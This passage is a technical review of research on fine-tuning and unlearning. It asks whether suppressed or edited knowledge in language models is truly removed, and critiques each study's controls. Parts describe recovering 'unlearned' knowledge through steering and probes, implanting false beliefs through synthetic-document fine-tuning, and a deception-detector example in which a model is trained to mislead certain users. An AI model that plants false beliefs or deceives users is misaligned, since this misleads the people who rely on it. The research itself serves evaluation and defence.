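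A model may also relearn an old ability with less training than a never-trained control because part of the ability survived. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. After 4,000 updates on French, a model first trained on German predicted German text with 25.9% accuracy, even with the original German version of its text-generating component restored. That component scored 25.4% when it received shuffled audio representations, so by this measure the model had almost completely lost its ability to recognise German speech.

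After much more training on French, the model that had first learned German still relearned it in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had only learned French needed to learn it, and 12.8% fewer than one that had started with English, so the advantage was partly specific to German. The surviving traces of German were mostly low-level features in the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio, below the level at which the model best distinguishes speech sounds. When Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models, exchanging these early layers reduced the advantage most.

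### A grammar with deleted rules

These relearning tests start from one or a few points after fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead followed small transformers through up to 10 million steps of fine-tuning. The training data came from an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model.

In the main version, a sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces this symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. At each level, every symbol has six equally likely replacement pairs, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so the tokens always determine the rules that produced them. The grammar allows $24 \times 6^{15}$ sequences, or about 11 trillion, far more than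 are used in training.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. This second stage introduced no new rules and didn't explicitly penalise the deleted ones. It is a bit like taking a model that writes both "sofa" and "couch" and training it on texts that contain only "sofa". The model should stop writing "couch", but it may still process the word correctly when it appears in the input.

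Luo and colleagues tracked the model's outputs and representations throughout training. They had the model generate sequences, identified the rules it had used, and calculated the share that had been deleted. They also replaced a pair in the context with a deleted synonym and measured the similarity between the model's final-layer vectors before and after the replacement. The similarity is close to 1 if the model treats the two as synonyms. Finally, they trained a linear probe on sequences that used only kept rules to identify the underlying symbol, then tested it on sequences where that symbol used a deleted rule.

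The third measure, use in context, required the model to predict the last token of a sequence that contained deleted rules earlier on but whose correct continuation used only kept ones. A model that no longer understood the deleted rules would predict this token badly, even if it had learned not to write them.

### Quick suppression and slow loss

The share of deleted rules in the sequences the model generated fell quickly from one half to near zero at all four levels. The representations of those rules barely changed at first and began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more steps. Predictions from contexts with deleted rules got worse at about the same time. Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in larger versions of the grammar, with eight or ten rules per symbol.

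For most of fine-tuning, the model still understood the deleted rules as input but almost never wrote them. Understanding the rules is necessary for an intact ability, but it isn't the same as having the old answer ready. When people say that the old answer survives in the middle layers, they usually mean that the model works out the deleted continuation and then overrides it near the end. The experiment doesn't test this, and its similarity measure comes from the last layer.

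Including deleted rules in a prompt did not bring the old behaviour back either. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, it usually identified the symbol that this half stood for and continued with kept rules. Much later in training, it often failed to produce a valid match for that half.

### Why the times differ

Suppression was faster for rules at the bottom of the hierarchy than at the top. If $k$ rules per symbol remain, the time to suppress the deleted rules at level $\ell$ is roughly proportional to $k^{\ell/2}$. With three rules per symbol remaining, each level takes $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as long as the one below, and the top level about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one.

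Luo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training signal, which depends on how much the correct next-token probabilities have changed. At the bottom level, a token has about six possible partners, each with a probability of about 1/6. After the deletion, three have a probability of 1/3 and three have zero, so every probability changes by 1/6. Higher up, a symbol can lead to the next token through many combinations of rules. Their effects partly average out, so each token's probability changes less.

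This explanation only partly succeeds. Its derivation assumes that the network's internal features are fixed and that training changes only how the model combines them. A simplified version of the network that behaved roughly this way matched the real timing at the bottom level but was too slow at the higher ones. So even the fast suppression seems to involve more than a new way of combining unchanged features, although the representations of synonyms still match.

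The slow loss has a different proposed cause, which is the accumulation of random changes to the weights. Each training step uses a small sample of the data, so its update contains noise. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, every update changes a weight by an amount of roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, after $t$ steps it has moved about

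$$\eta t.$$

If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is only

$$\eta\sqrt{t}.$$

To move a given distance $d$, a consistent push therefore takes $d/\eta$ steps, while random movement takes $(d/\eta)^2$. If the training signal drives suppression and noise drives the loss of representations, their times should depend on the learning rate as follows:

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{loss}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

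Suppose, for illustration, that at a learning rate of 0.0001 suppression takes 1,000 steps and the loss of representations takes a million. The other two rows follow from these numbers and the scaling laws.

| Learning rate | Suppression | Loss of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 500 steps | 250,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps |

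Halving the learning rate doubles the time a model takes to stop using the deleted rules and quadruples the time it takes to lose its representations of them, so the ratio of the second time to the first also doubles. After 500,000 steps, all three models would have stopped using the rules, but only the one with the highest learning rate would have lost its representations of them.

Luo and colleagues tested these laws with three learning rates, the largest ten times the smallest. Rescaling time by the learning rate made the generation curves coincide, and rescaling it by the square of the learning rate did the same for the representation curves. In the later stage, the distance between the current and original weights grew roughly with the square root of time, as the noise account predicts.

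Representations might also have deteriorated because training kept lowering the probabilities of the deleted rules. To test this, the researchers changed the training objective so that it ignored any wrong token whose logit was already more than 8 below the highest. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression therefore does not explain the deterioration, at least in this grammar.

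### Weight decay and a pull towards the original weights

If drift destroys the representations, it should be possible to speed up or prevent the loss by changing how far the weights move. Luo and colleagues did both. Weight decay, a common setting in ordinary training, shrinks the weights a little at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

A pull towards the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ uses a similar update with a different target:

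$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0 - \theta).$$

Acting alone, either one takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to bring the weights close to its target. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 100,000 steps. Weight decay made the model lose its representations earlier if this time was shorter than the model normally took to lose them, and had little effect if it was longer.

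The pull towards the original weights delayed the loss, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither setting changed the timing of the initial suppression, and the model hardly used the deleted rules afterwards, even under the strongest pull. A model can therefore keep a changed behaviour for a very long time while staying close to its original weights, so long fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the old representations are gone.

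### Relearning from different points in training

Luo and colleagues also resumed training on the full grammar from many points during fine-tuning, although they report only one seed for this test. They counted the steps until the share of deleted rules at each level rose back above 45%. Relearning took longer the later it started, and this increase began while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Fine-tuning had kept making the deleted rules less probable, so relearning had more suppression to undo even before the representations deteriorated.

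When relearning started after the fast suppression but before the slow loss, the model relearned the rules of the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. It relearned the bottom-level rules more slowly than an untrained network learned them, whatever the starting point, even when the representations were intact. At the latest starting point, the representations of the deleted rules were gone, but the model still relearned the top-level rules faster than the untrained network learned them.

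Relearning speed can therefore be a misleading measure of what a model has retained. A model can be slow to start using a deleted rule again even though it still understands the rule, and it can relearn quickly even after the measured representations have disappeared.

### English and French

To see whether anything similar happens with natural language, Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model with about 34 million parameters on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French.

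The model's internal handling of French changed only after about 100 steps. Its final vectors for French sentences then became much more similar to those for the same sentences with most of their words shuffled, which suggests that the model had become worse at representing coherent French. Around the same time, French context became less useful for predicting an English sentence. Until then, coherent French context had helped about as much as English context did.

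The relearning test included a control model trained only on English. When the researchers reintroduced French at step 100, the fine-tuned model almost immediately returned to the bilingual model's level. When they reintroduced it at step 1,000 or later, the fine-tuned model needed much more training, almost as much as the English-only model. The English-only model learned French faster than a randomly initialised one. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with a randomly initialised one would therefore have overstated how much French it retained, because part of its advantage came from knowing English.

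The results were similar when the researchers removed English instead of French, and when they replaced French with Turkish, whose grammar differs much more from English. But the gap between suppression and loss was far smaller than with the artificial grammar. The researchers pre-trained three models but used only one seed for each kind of fine-tuning. They report no runs with different learning rates, so this experiment doesn't show that accumulated noise causes the later loss in natural language.

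They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single style of indentation or string formatting. They reported that a similar separation appeared only "in limited cases". Their conclusion that the separation is general in natural-language fine-tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

The main experiment also differs from implanting a false fact, because it removes some of the model's options and leaves the others correct, whereas training a model to answer "tiger" requires a new association that conflicts with the old one. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level's rules with newly drawn ones, the model first lost much of its ability to use context, then relearned it for the new grammar. They measured representations of the new grammar in that test, so it can't show how long representations of the old one lasted.

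### Intact at which step?

If representations can outlast a behaviour and still disappear later, a claim that an ability is intact after fine-tuning is incomplete unless it specifies when during training the ability was tested. Luo and colleagues suggest that many large models whose suppressed abilities people can still draw out are in the period between suppression of the behaviour and loss of the representations. This is plausible, but the number of training steps alone can't show whether a model is in this period, because the boundaries also depend on the learning rate, weight decay and data.

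The wrapper experiments support the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues also worked with models built with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into transformer weights. After fine-tuning with a moderate learning rate, even very gentle retraining revived the original counting ability. After fine-tuning with a rate ten times higher, their attempt to revive it failed. Fine-tuning can therefore either leave the underlying ability intact beneath a wrapper or remove it, even in the same kind of model on the same task.

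Churina and colleagues took their later copy of the model at step 11,610, but "tiger" may have overtaken "cheetah" in the output much earlier. The old association could have been intact when the answer changed and badly damaged by step 11,610, while the model kept answering "tiger". Comparing each of several saved copies with a model that had never learned the association would help show when any damage occurred.

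## Whether suppressed knowledge can be recovered after unlearning and editing

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, such as private details about a person, and knowledge editing is supposed to replace one fact with another. If the last layers only hide an answer that the rest of the model can still produce, the method has failed, even if the outputs look good. Researchers call this suppression, as opposed to deletion. Suppression usually doesn't matter in other fine-tuning, most of which aims to change the model's outputs.

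As in the relearning experiments, a recovery test needs a control, in this case a model trained the same way but without the unwanted material.

### Forgotten authors in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, whom no model could know from pre-training. They translated the questions into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about all the authors, usually in one language, and then trained the models to forget 1% of the authors. In the main experiments, the unlearning stage rewarded replies such as "I don't know" over the true answer.

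When Qwen learned and then unlearned facts about a set of authors in English, its score on those authors fell from 93% to about 3%. Unlearning also spread between languages. A model taught about the authors in Turkish scored only 11% on English questions about them, yet unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points.

The researchers compared each layer's vectors at the last token of a question before and after unlearning. The cosine similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and dropped in the later ones. They conclude that unlearning mainly affects the late layers that produce the answer in a particular language, and that the underlying knowledge probably remains accessible.

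The similarity curves are weak evidence for this. Similarity scores in general don't measure how a difference affects the output, and here the cosines were high even for unrelated questions. The vector at the end of a question also contains much besides the answer, such as the topic and wording, so a model that had never learned about these authors might produce nearly the same vectors in the early and middle layers. The right baseline would be a model taught only about the other 99% of authors. Xiang and colleagues themselves caution that high similarity doesn't guarantee that two models retrieve the same facts.

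The researchers also plotted the vectors along the two directions of greatest variation and found changes at earlier layers. For Chinese questions, the models before and after unlearning were already clearly separate at layer 10. The unlearned model did not return to the original base model's cluster, which the researchers take as a sign that knowledge remains. But even a perfectly unlearned model would retain knowledge of the other authors, so it shouldn't match a model that has no knowledge of any of them.

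The transfer from English to Turkish is also hard to explain if unlearning changes only how the model produces English. Unlearning must have changed something the two languages share, possibly a general tendency to decline the question, which might still take effect in late layers.

A steering experiment gives much better evidence that the facts survived. The researchers trained a separate copy to forget different authors and measured the average shift this caused in its internal states. They then reversed that shift in the original unlearned model while it answered questions about the authors it had been trained to forget. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, far more than random vectors did. Because the shift came from questions about other authors, it could hardly have supplied the missing facts, so most of what came back must have been in the unlearned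 model's weights.

These percentages are upper estimates because the researchers tuned the intervention on the same questions they used to measure recovery. Some of the gain may come from lucky guesses once the model stops declining to answer. Applying the same intervention to a model that had never learned about these authors would show how many correct answers to expect from guessing. The model had learned the facts through fine-tuning shortly before, so the result may not hold for knowledge from pre-training.

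### Two bounds on what unlearning removes

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that even if a model no longer outputs a piece of knowledge, that doesn't guarantee the knowledge has been deleted, because the output and the internal representation depend on different parts of the model. They use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$.

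Let $S$ be the content of the correct answer, $C$ the text so far, $R$ the hidden vector just before the unembedding $W$, and $Z$ the token the model outputs. For any direction $v$ of length 1, we can write

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

Here $r_0$ is the average vector, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for answers with content $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$.

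If moving along $v$ adds the same amount to every logit, the output probabilities don't change. The quantity $\varepsilon$ measures how far $v$ is from this ideal:

$$\varepsilon = \min_\lambda \max_t |w_t \cdot v - \lambda|.$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the information in the hidden vector and an upper bound on the information in the output:

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

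Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\zeta$, and $\mathsf{N}$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a normal distribution. Suppose that $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 15 and that $\tau^2 = 1$. The hidden vector then contains at least 2 bits of information about the answer. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output contains at most about 0.002 bits. Training could therefore remove nearly all information about the answer from the output by changing only $W$, without removing anything from $R$.

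Information along a direction that the unembedding ignores has no effect on the next token. This general point holds without the bounds, from which we can learn little about real language models.

The proof assumes that $\zeta$ is normally distributed noise, independent of the prompt and the answer. In an ordinary network with fixed weights, the text so far determines $R$, so there is no such noise. The lower bound also requires answers to vary continuously. For a finite list of possible answers, the entropy power is zero, so the lower bound on the information is also zero.

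The two bounds also measure different things, because only the upper bound is conditional on the text so far. If a question has one correct answer, the question already determines $S$, so the conditional information is zero even for the original model, which answers correctly. Without that condition, a hidden vector that merely identifies the question contains full information about the answer, since anyone with an answer key could look it up. The lower bound can therefore be high even for a model that never learned the fact.

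### Reading answers from the hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether the hidden layers of unlearned models still yield the forgotten answers. They trained a new unembedding for each layer on 80% of the forgotten questions, then scored the answers it generated from that layer's vectors on the remaining 20%. The models had undergone several kinds of unlearning on TOFU, news articles and hazardous biology.

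On TOFU, the hidden layers of almost all the models leaked more than their outputs did. On the news articles, the outputs reproduced almost none of the original wording after most methods, but the new unembeddings recovered a significant amount of it from several layers. In one example, a model gave the year of a party as 2004, while the unembedding at layer 28 of 32 gave the correct year, 2005.

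The new unembeddings could have learned some of the answers during their own training, since each is a large matrix trained on the material the model was supposed to have forgotten. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so unless the split kept all of an author's questions together, a new unembedding could learn an author's nationality from one question and use it to answer another. The researchers did not run the same test on a model trained without the forgotten material, so we can't tell how much of the score came from the unlearned model and how much from the new unembedding.

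### Forgotten classes in image classifiers

Researchers have run this control on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Unlearning is meant to remove a class such as "airplane". These models don't store facts or write text, so the results only show how recovery tests can behave.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, froze the features that unlearned classifiers compute just before the final layer and trained a linear probe on them with labelled images of all the classes. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning a single class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are standard image sets with 10 and 100 classes.

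| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned by raising the error on the class | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |

After unlearning with random labels, the probe recovers nearly all of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it also reaches 77.4% on a model that never saw the class. Features learned from cars, ships and birds are evidently enough to separate airplanes from them once a probe has labelled examples. Only the 15 points above this baseline suggest that something specific to the class survived. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the model that had never seen the class than on either unlearned model.

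Gao and colleagues also show that a model's outputs are weak evidence of whether unlearning has changed its features. They applied the random-label method to the final layer alone, which can't remove anything from the features. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly higher than after unlearning with the full model. They also prove that in an idealised classifier with fixed features, raising the error on one class turns that class's output vector to point directly away from its average feature vector, while the features still separate the class perfectly.

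### Does restoring features reveal knowledge or put it back?

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods by restoring features from the original model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and picked out those most specific to the forgotten class. For each such feature $j$, they changed the unlearned model's value on an image to

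$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big).$$

The unlearned model's remaining layers then classified the image. If accuracy on the forgotten class rose, the researchers concluded that the method had only suppressed knowledge of the class. After random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the class "bird" rose from 0% to 100% at each of the three layers they tested.

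The features added here come from a model that still recognises the birds, taken as it recognises them, whereas the vector in the steering experiment on forgotten authors came from questions about other authors. The factor of 10 also raises the features well beyond their original values. If a feature had a value of 3 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 21. A positive result therefore shows that the later layers can turn a very strong "bird" signal into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model still produces such a signal.

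For comparison, Jang and colleagues also trained the pre-trained network on CIFAR-10 without any birds. The same restoration raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They attribute this to general features from pre-training, which used a much larger collection of images. That may be part of the reason, but the test still indicates suppression in a model that never learned the CIFAR-10 bird class. It therefore can't show that the other methods left behind anything that came from training on birds.

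A failed restoration doesn't prove deletion either. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout for one method, which resets some of the layers, and Jang and colleagues call this effective deletion. But the restoration formula adds only differences between the two models. If the reset affects only layers after the one being tested, the features at the tested layer are identical in both models, so the formula changes nothing. Restoration also sometimes lowered accuracy. After another method, restoration at layer 8 reduced accuracy on birds from 12.2% to 0.1%, probably because the amplified features disrupted the later layers.

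It also matters whether a recovered output responds only to the right inputs. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows this in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them, so features have to share directions. In one version, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers trained only the output side to stop reconstructing B, then tried two ways of recovering it.

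Restoring B's output bias, a single constant, raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. The signal was still present, but below the threshold at which the output switches on. The other intervention removed the threshold by taking the absolute value of B's score. This also made the output larger, but mostly when B was absent, so the AUC fell to 0.159. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would have counted both as recoveries. Jang and colleagues report accuracy after restoration only for images of the forgotten class, so we don't know how often the restored models would assign other images to that class.

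### When an edited fact returns

Knowledge editing usually targets a single fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what they call superficial editing, where an edit works on a plain prompt but fails when the prompt includes additional context. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes the plain prompt correctly, but goes back to Biden if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president.

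The added context was a question of this kind, a repetition of the old answer, or an encyclopedia summary about it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, seven editing methods succeeded on 95% to 100% of the plain prompts. When the summary came before the prompt, the edited models returned to the old answer in 35% to 73% of cases. These figures overstate how often edits fail in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases where at least one of three editing methods had already failed.

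To find out how the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues copied residual vectors from the run with added context into the run with the plain prompt. In the early layers, copying the vector at the last token of the subject ("United States") had the largest effect. It made the new answer less likely, but not less likely than the old one. In the late layers, copying the vector at the last position had the largest effect, and it made the old answer more likely than the new one.

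The researchers suggest that the context weakens the new fact in early layers and that attention in late layers then brings in the old one. Logit lens results at the subject's position fit the first part of this account. With the added context, the new answer was less probable between about layers 5 and 15, while the old answer ranked even lower. However, the lens is often unreliable in early layers, so a low rank doesn't show that the old fact was absent there.

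The evidence for the role of late attention is causal. When the researchers switched off selected late attention layers, copying the last position's vector no longer put the old answer ahead. They also removed individual heads whose output pointed towards the old answer. In a Llama model edited with ROME, a widely used editing method, removing these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. The old answer still remained ahead on average in all six combinations of model and editing method, so these heads explain only part of its return.

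Xie and colleagues then split each head's output matrix into directions and found that a small share of them provided much of the support for the old answer. Removing the top 5% of directions in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 53%. They conclude that these heads and directions encode the original knowledge.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the added context names or describes the old answer. A head that copied "Biden" from the prompt would also point towards "Biden" at the last position, and removing it would also make that answer less likely. *Overthinking the Truth* found late heads that copy false labels similarly. Putting a third person's name in the same context could help separate copying from memory. If the edited model named that person just as often, the edit would still be fragile, but the old answer's return would be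 little evidence that the weights still held the old fact.

The researchers found a similar pattern in an unlearned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Removing the top 5% of the directions they had identified lowered the forgotten answer's probability from 54% to 35%.

### Training the intermediate layers directly

If ordinary unlearning leaves information in the hidden layers, an obvious response is to include those layers in the training objective. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with a method they call PARS. It trains probes on several hidden layers to predict the forgotten text, then changes the model so that even the best probes do badly. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\phi^*$ for the best probes and $P$ for the set of layers under attack, the objective is

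$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell \in P} L^{(\ell)}_{\text{probe}}(\theta, \phi^*).$$

The first two terms come from ordinary unlearning, which suppresses the answers to be forgotten while preserving the others. The last term rewards the model when the probes make errors.

The table compares the original model, a standard unlearning method (NPO), a version designed to resist relearning (SAM), and PARS on the news articles. "Relearning" means brief further training on a small part of the forgotten material. The scores measure overlap with the original wording or the correct answers, and lower scores mean less leakage.

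| Method | Wording | Wording after relearning | Facts | Facts after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS makes the wording harder to recover. Compared with SAM, it lowers the score after relearning by about 35% for wording and 10% for facts, although the paper's text gives 61% and 19%. But even before relearning, PARS scores 40.1 on the facts, almost the same as the other methods. Some of the recovery may also be new learning, since the paper includes no comparison with a model that had never seen the articles.

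The text describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but the reported score falls only from 26.7 to 13.0. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per question instead of one, the leakage score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model. After relearning, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4.

Training the intermediate layers doesn't guarantee even this much. An older method, RMU, pushes the hidden states at chosen layers away from their usual values when the model processes the forgotten material. On TOFU, its leakage score over 64 samples was 96.7, higher than before unlearning, so disrupting hidden states can change a model's usual answer without removing the information behind it.

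For image classifiers, Gao and colleagues prevent the final layer from hiding a class by setting each class's output vector to that class's average feature vector, so the model has to change its features to forget. Combined with one unlearning method on CIFAR-10, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to 31%, far below the 77% for a model that never saw the class. Accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%, about two points below the original model's. But the model itself still recognised 13% of the forgotten images. With the random-label method, it hardly forgot the class and still recognised 81% of the images.

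When Samanta and colleagues trained the input side of their small network at the same rate as the output side, the representation itself changed. The length of B's internal vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the output bias no longer helped (AUC 0.501). A linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance, though more flexible predictors could still detect traces of B. Training the network only on its other outputs could also weaken B, because B's signal interfered with them in the shared space.

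## Whether a changed answer carries over into reasoning

The later copy of Churina and colleagues' model names the tiger as the fastest animal. Suppose we asked it on which continent most animals of the fastest species live. Most cheetahs live in Africa, while wild tigers live in Asia. If the model answered "Asia", it would probably have reasoned from the implanted fact. "Africa" would suggest that the old fact still affects its reasoning, even though it no longer determines the direct answer. Any other answer would be harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to combine the facts.

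Most internal measurements so far concern one answer to one prompt, so they can't show whether a changed answer carries over into reasoning. We also can't infer how far a change carries over from its size or location, since even a constant vector added at one layer can affect many kinds of question.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why a single answer is weak evidence of a belief. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reaction to the name. To distinguish a reaction from a belief, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the belief would predict. To test an implanted fact, they can ask questions that require using the fact as one of several reasoning steps, raise it in unfamiliar contexts, and challenge the model to defend it.

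### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran all three kinds of test in *Believe It or Not* and also probed the model's internal states. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fell into four categories, which differ in how strongly they conflict with what the model had already learned.

| Category | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
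|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

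The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first changed only the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 system prompts that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that directly rewrites associations between a subject and an object. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which used LoRA to train the model on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

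The tests of generality used tasks that never mentioned the false fact. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and fine-tuned models usually used the false facts, except for some egregiously false ones, but models edited with AlphaEdit generally did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which makes single-sentence edits, while each fact here came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. But making more edits per claim did not consistently help.

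Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions had generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. The variety of the documents hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions about the fact, but models trained on more varied documents were much more likely to use it in related tasks. Two models can therefore give the new answer about equally often when asked directly and still differ greatly in whether they reason from it.

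Even a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, implanted facts strongly after ten passes through the documents, though poorly after one.

### Challenging the model

The prompted models were much less likely than the fine-tuned ones to keep the false facts when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. The results were similar when a second model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

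The form of the test may explain part of this difference. A prompted model has the false claim in its instructions, so it can give more weight to the newer instruction, while a fine-tuned model has no such text to disregard. But instructing a model to pretend that a fact was true also produced good results on direct questions and poor ones under scrutiny, which suggests that the fine-tuned models weren't just pretending.

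The egregious facts were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. The model had therefore kept the correct law in some usable form, and the context determined which law it used. The change would have looked deep if judged only by the physics problems, but shallow if judged only by the critique.

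The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and encouraged it to question its knowledge before answering. Longer written reasoning did not consistently reduce its belief in the facts, up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. It switched between the true and false versions in at most about 10% of cases, and for the plausible facts it usually switched from true to false.

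This is evidence of stability, but more reasoning might still expose the false fact. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held beliefs. A model that has written "450°F" may also keep using that figure simply because the text is now part of its input.

Some of the apparent belief may also come from a model becoming more willing to treat things as real in general, which would make it defend an implanted fact more readily. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested models that had each learned one false fact from synthetic documents. These models had become worse at telling real entities from invented ones, such as a fictional river.

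### What the truth probes show

Slocum and colleagues then used two kinds of probe to test whether the models represented the implanted facts as true. They trained the standard probe at layer 35 of Llama 70B on 200 general-knowledge questions paired with true and false answers. They applied it to the true and false versions of each implanted fact and counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

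Both prompted and fine-tuned models usually passed this test, except on the egregious facts. This suggests that the implanted claim resembles a true statement along the direction the probe has learned. Passing doesn't show that the belief is stable or that the old fact is gone. The prompted models also passed, but they often gave up the claim when challenged, so the probe may track what the model treats as true in the current context.

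In the second version, which the researchers call adversarial probing, they looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that were not implanted. They trained a linear probe at layer 15 on statements about 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The true implanted facts are an important control because without them, the probe could succeed just by recognising claims that came from synthetic documents.

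The adversarial probes identified most of the false facts. Among those implanted through synthetic documents, they missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The facts about later events had no old answer to override, so their similarity to genuine knowledge is weak evidence about overrides. When a new claim contradicted something the model had learned, the probes usually still distinguished it from genuine knowledge.

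Such a difference does not imply that the model disbelieves the claim, because the probe might detect only that the claim seems unusual. When the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to interpret one of the adversarial probes, they found features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did.

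Slocum and colleagues describe the facts that the probes miss as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, but the test shows only that a probe trained on the other facts didn't transfer to them. Any one of these facts could still differ from genuine knowledge in a way specific to that fact.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

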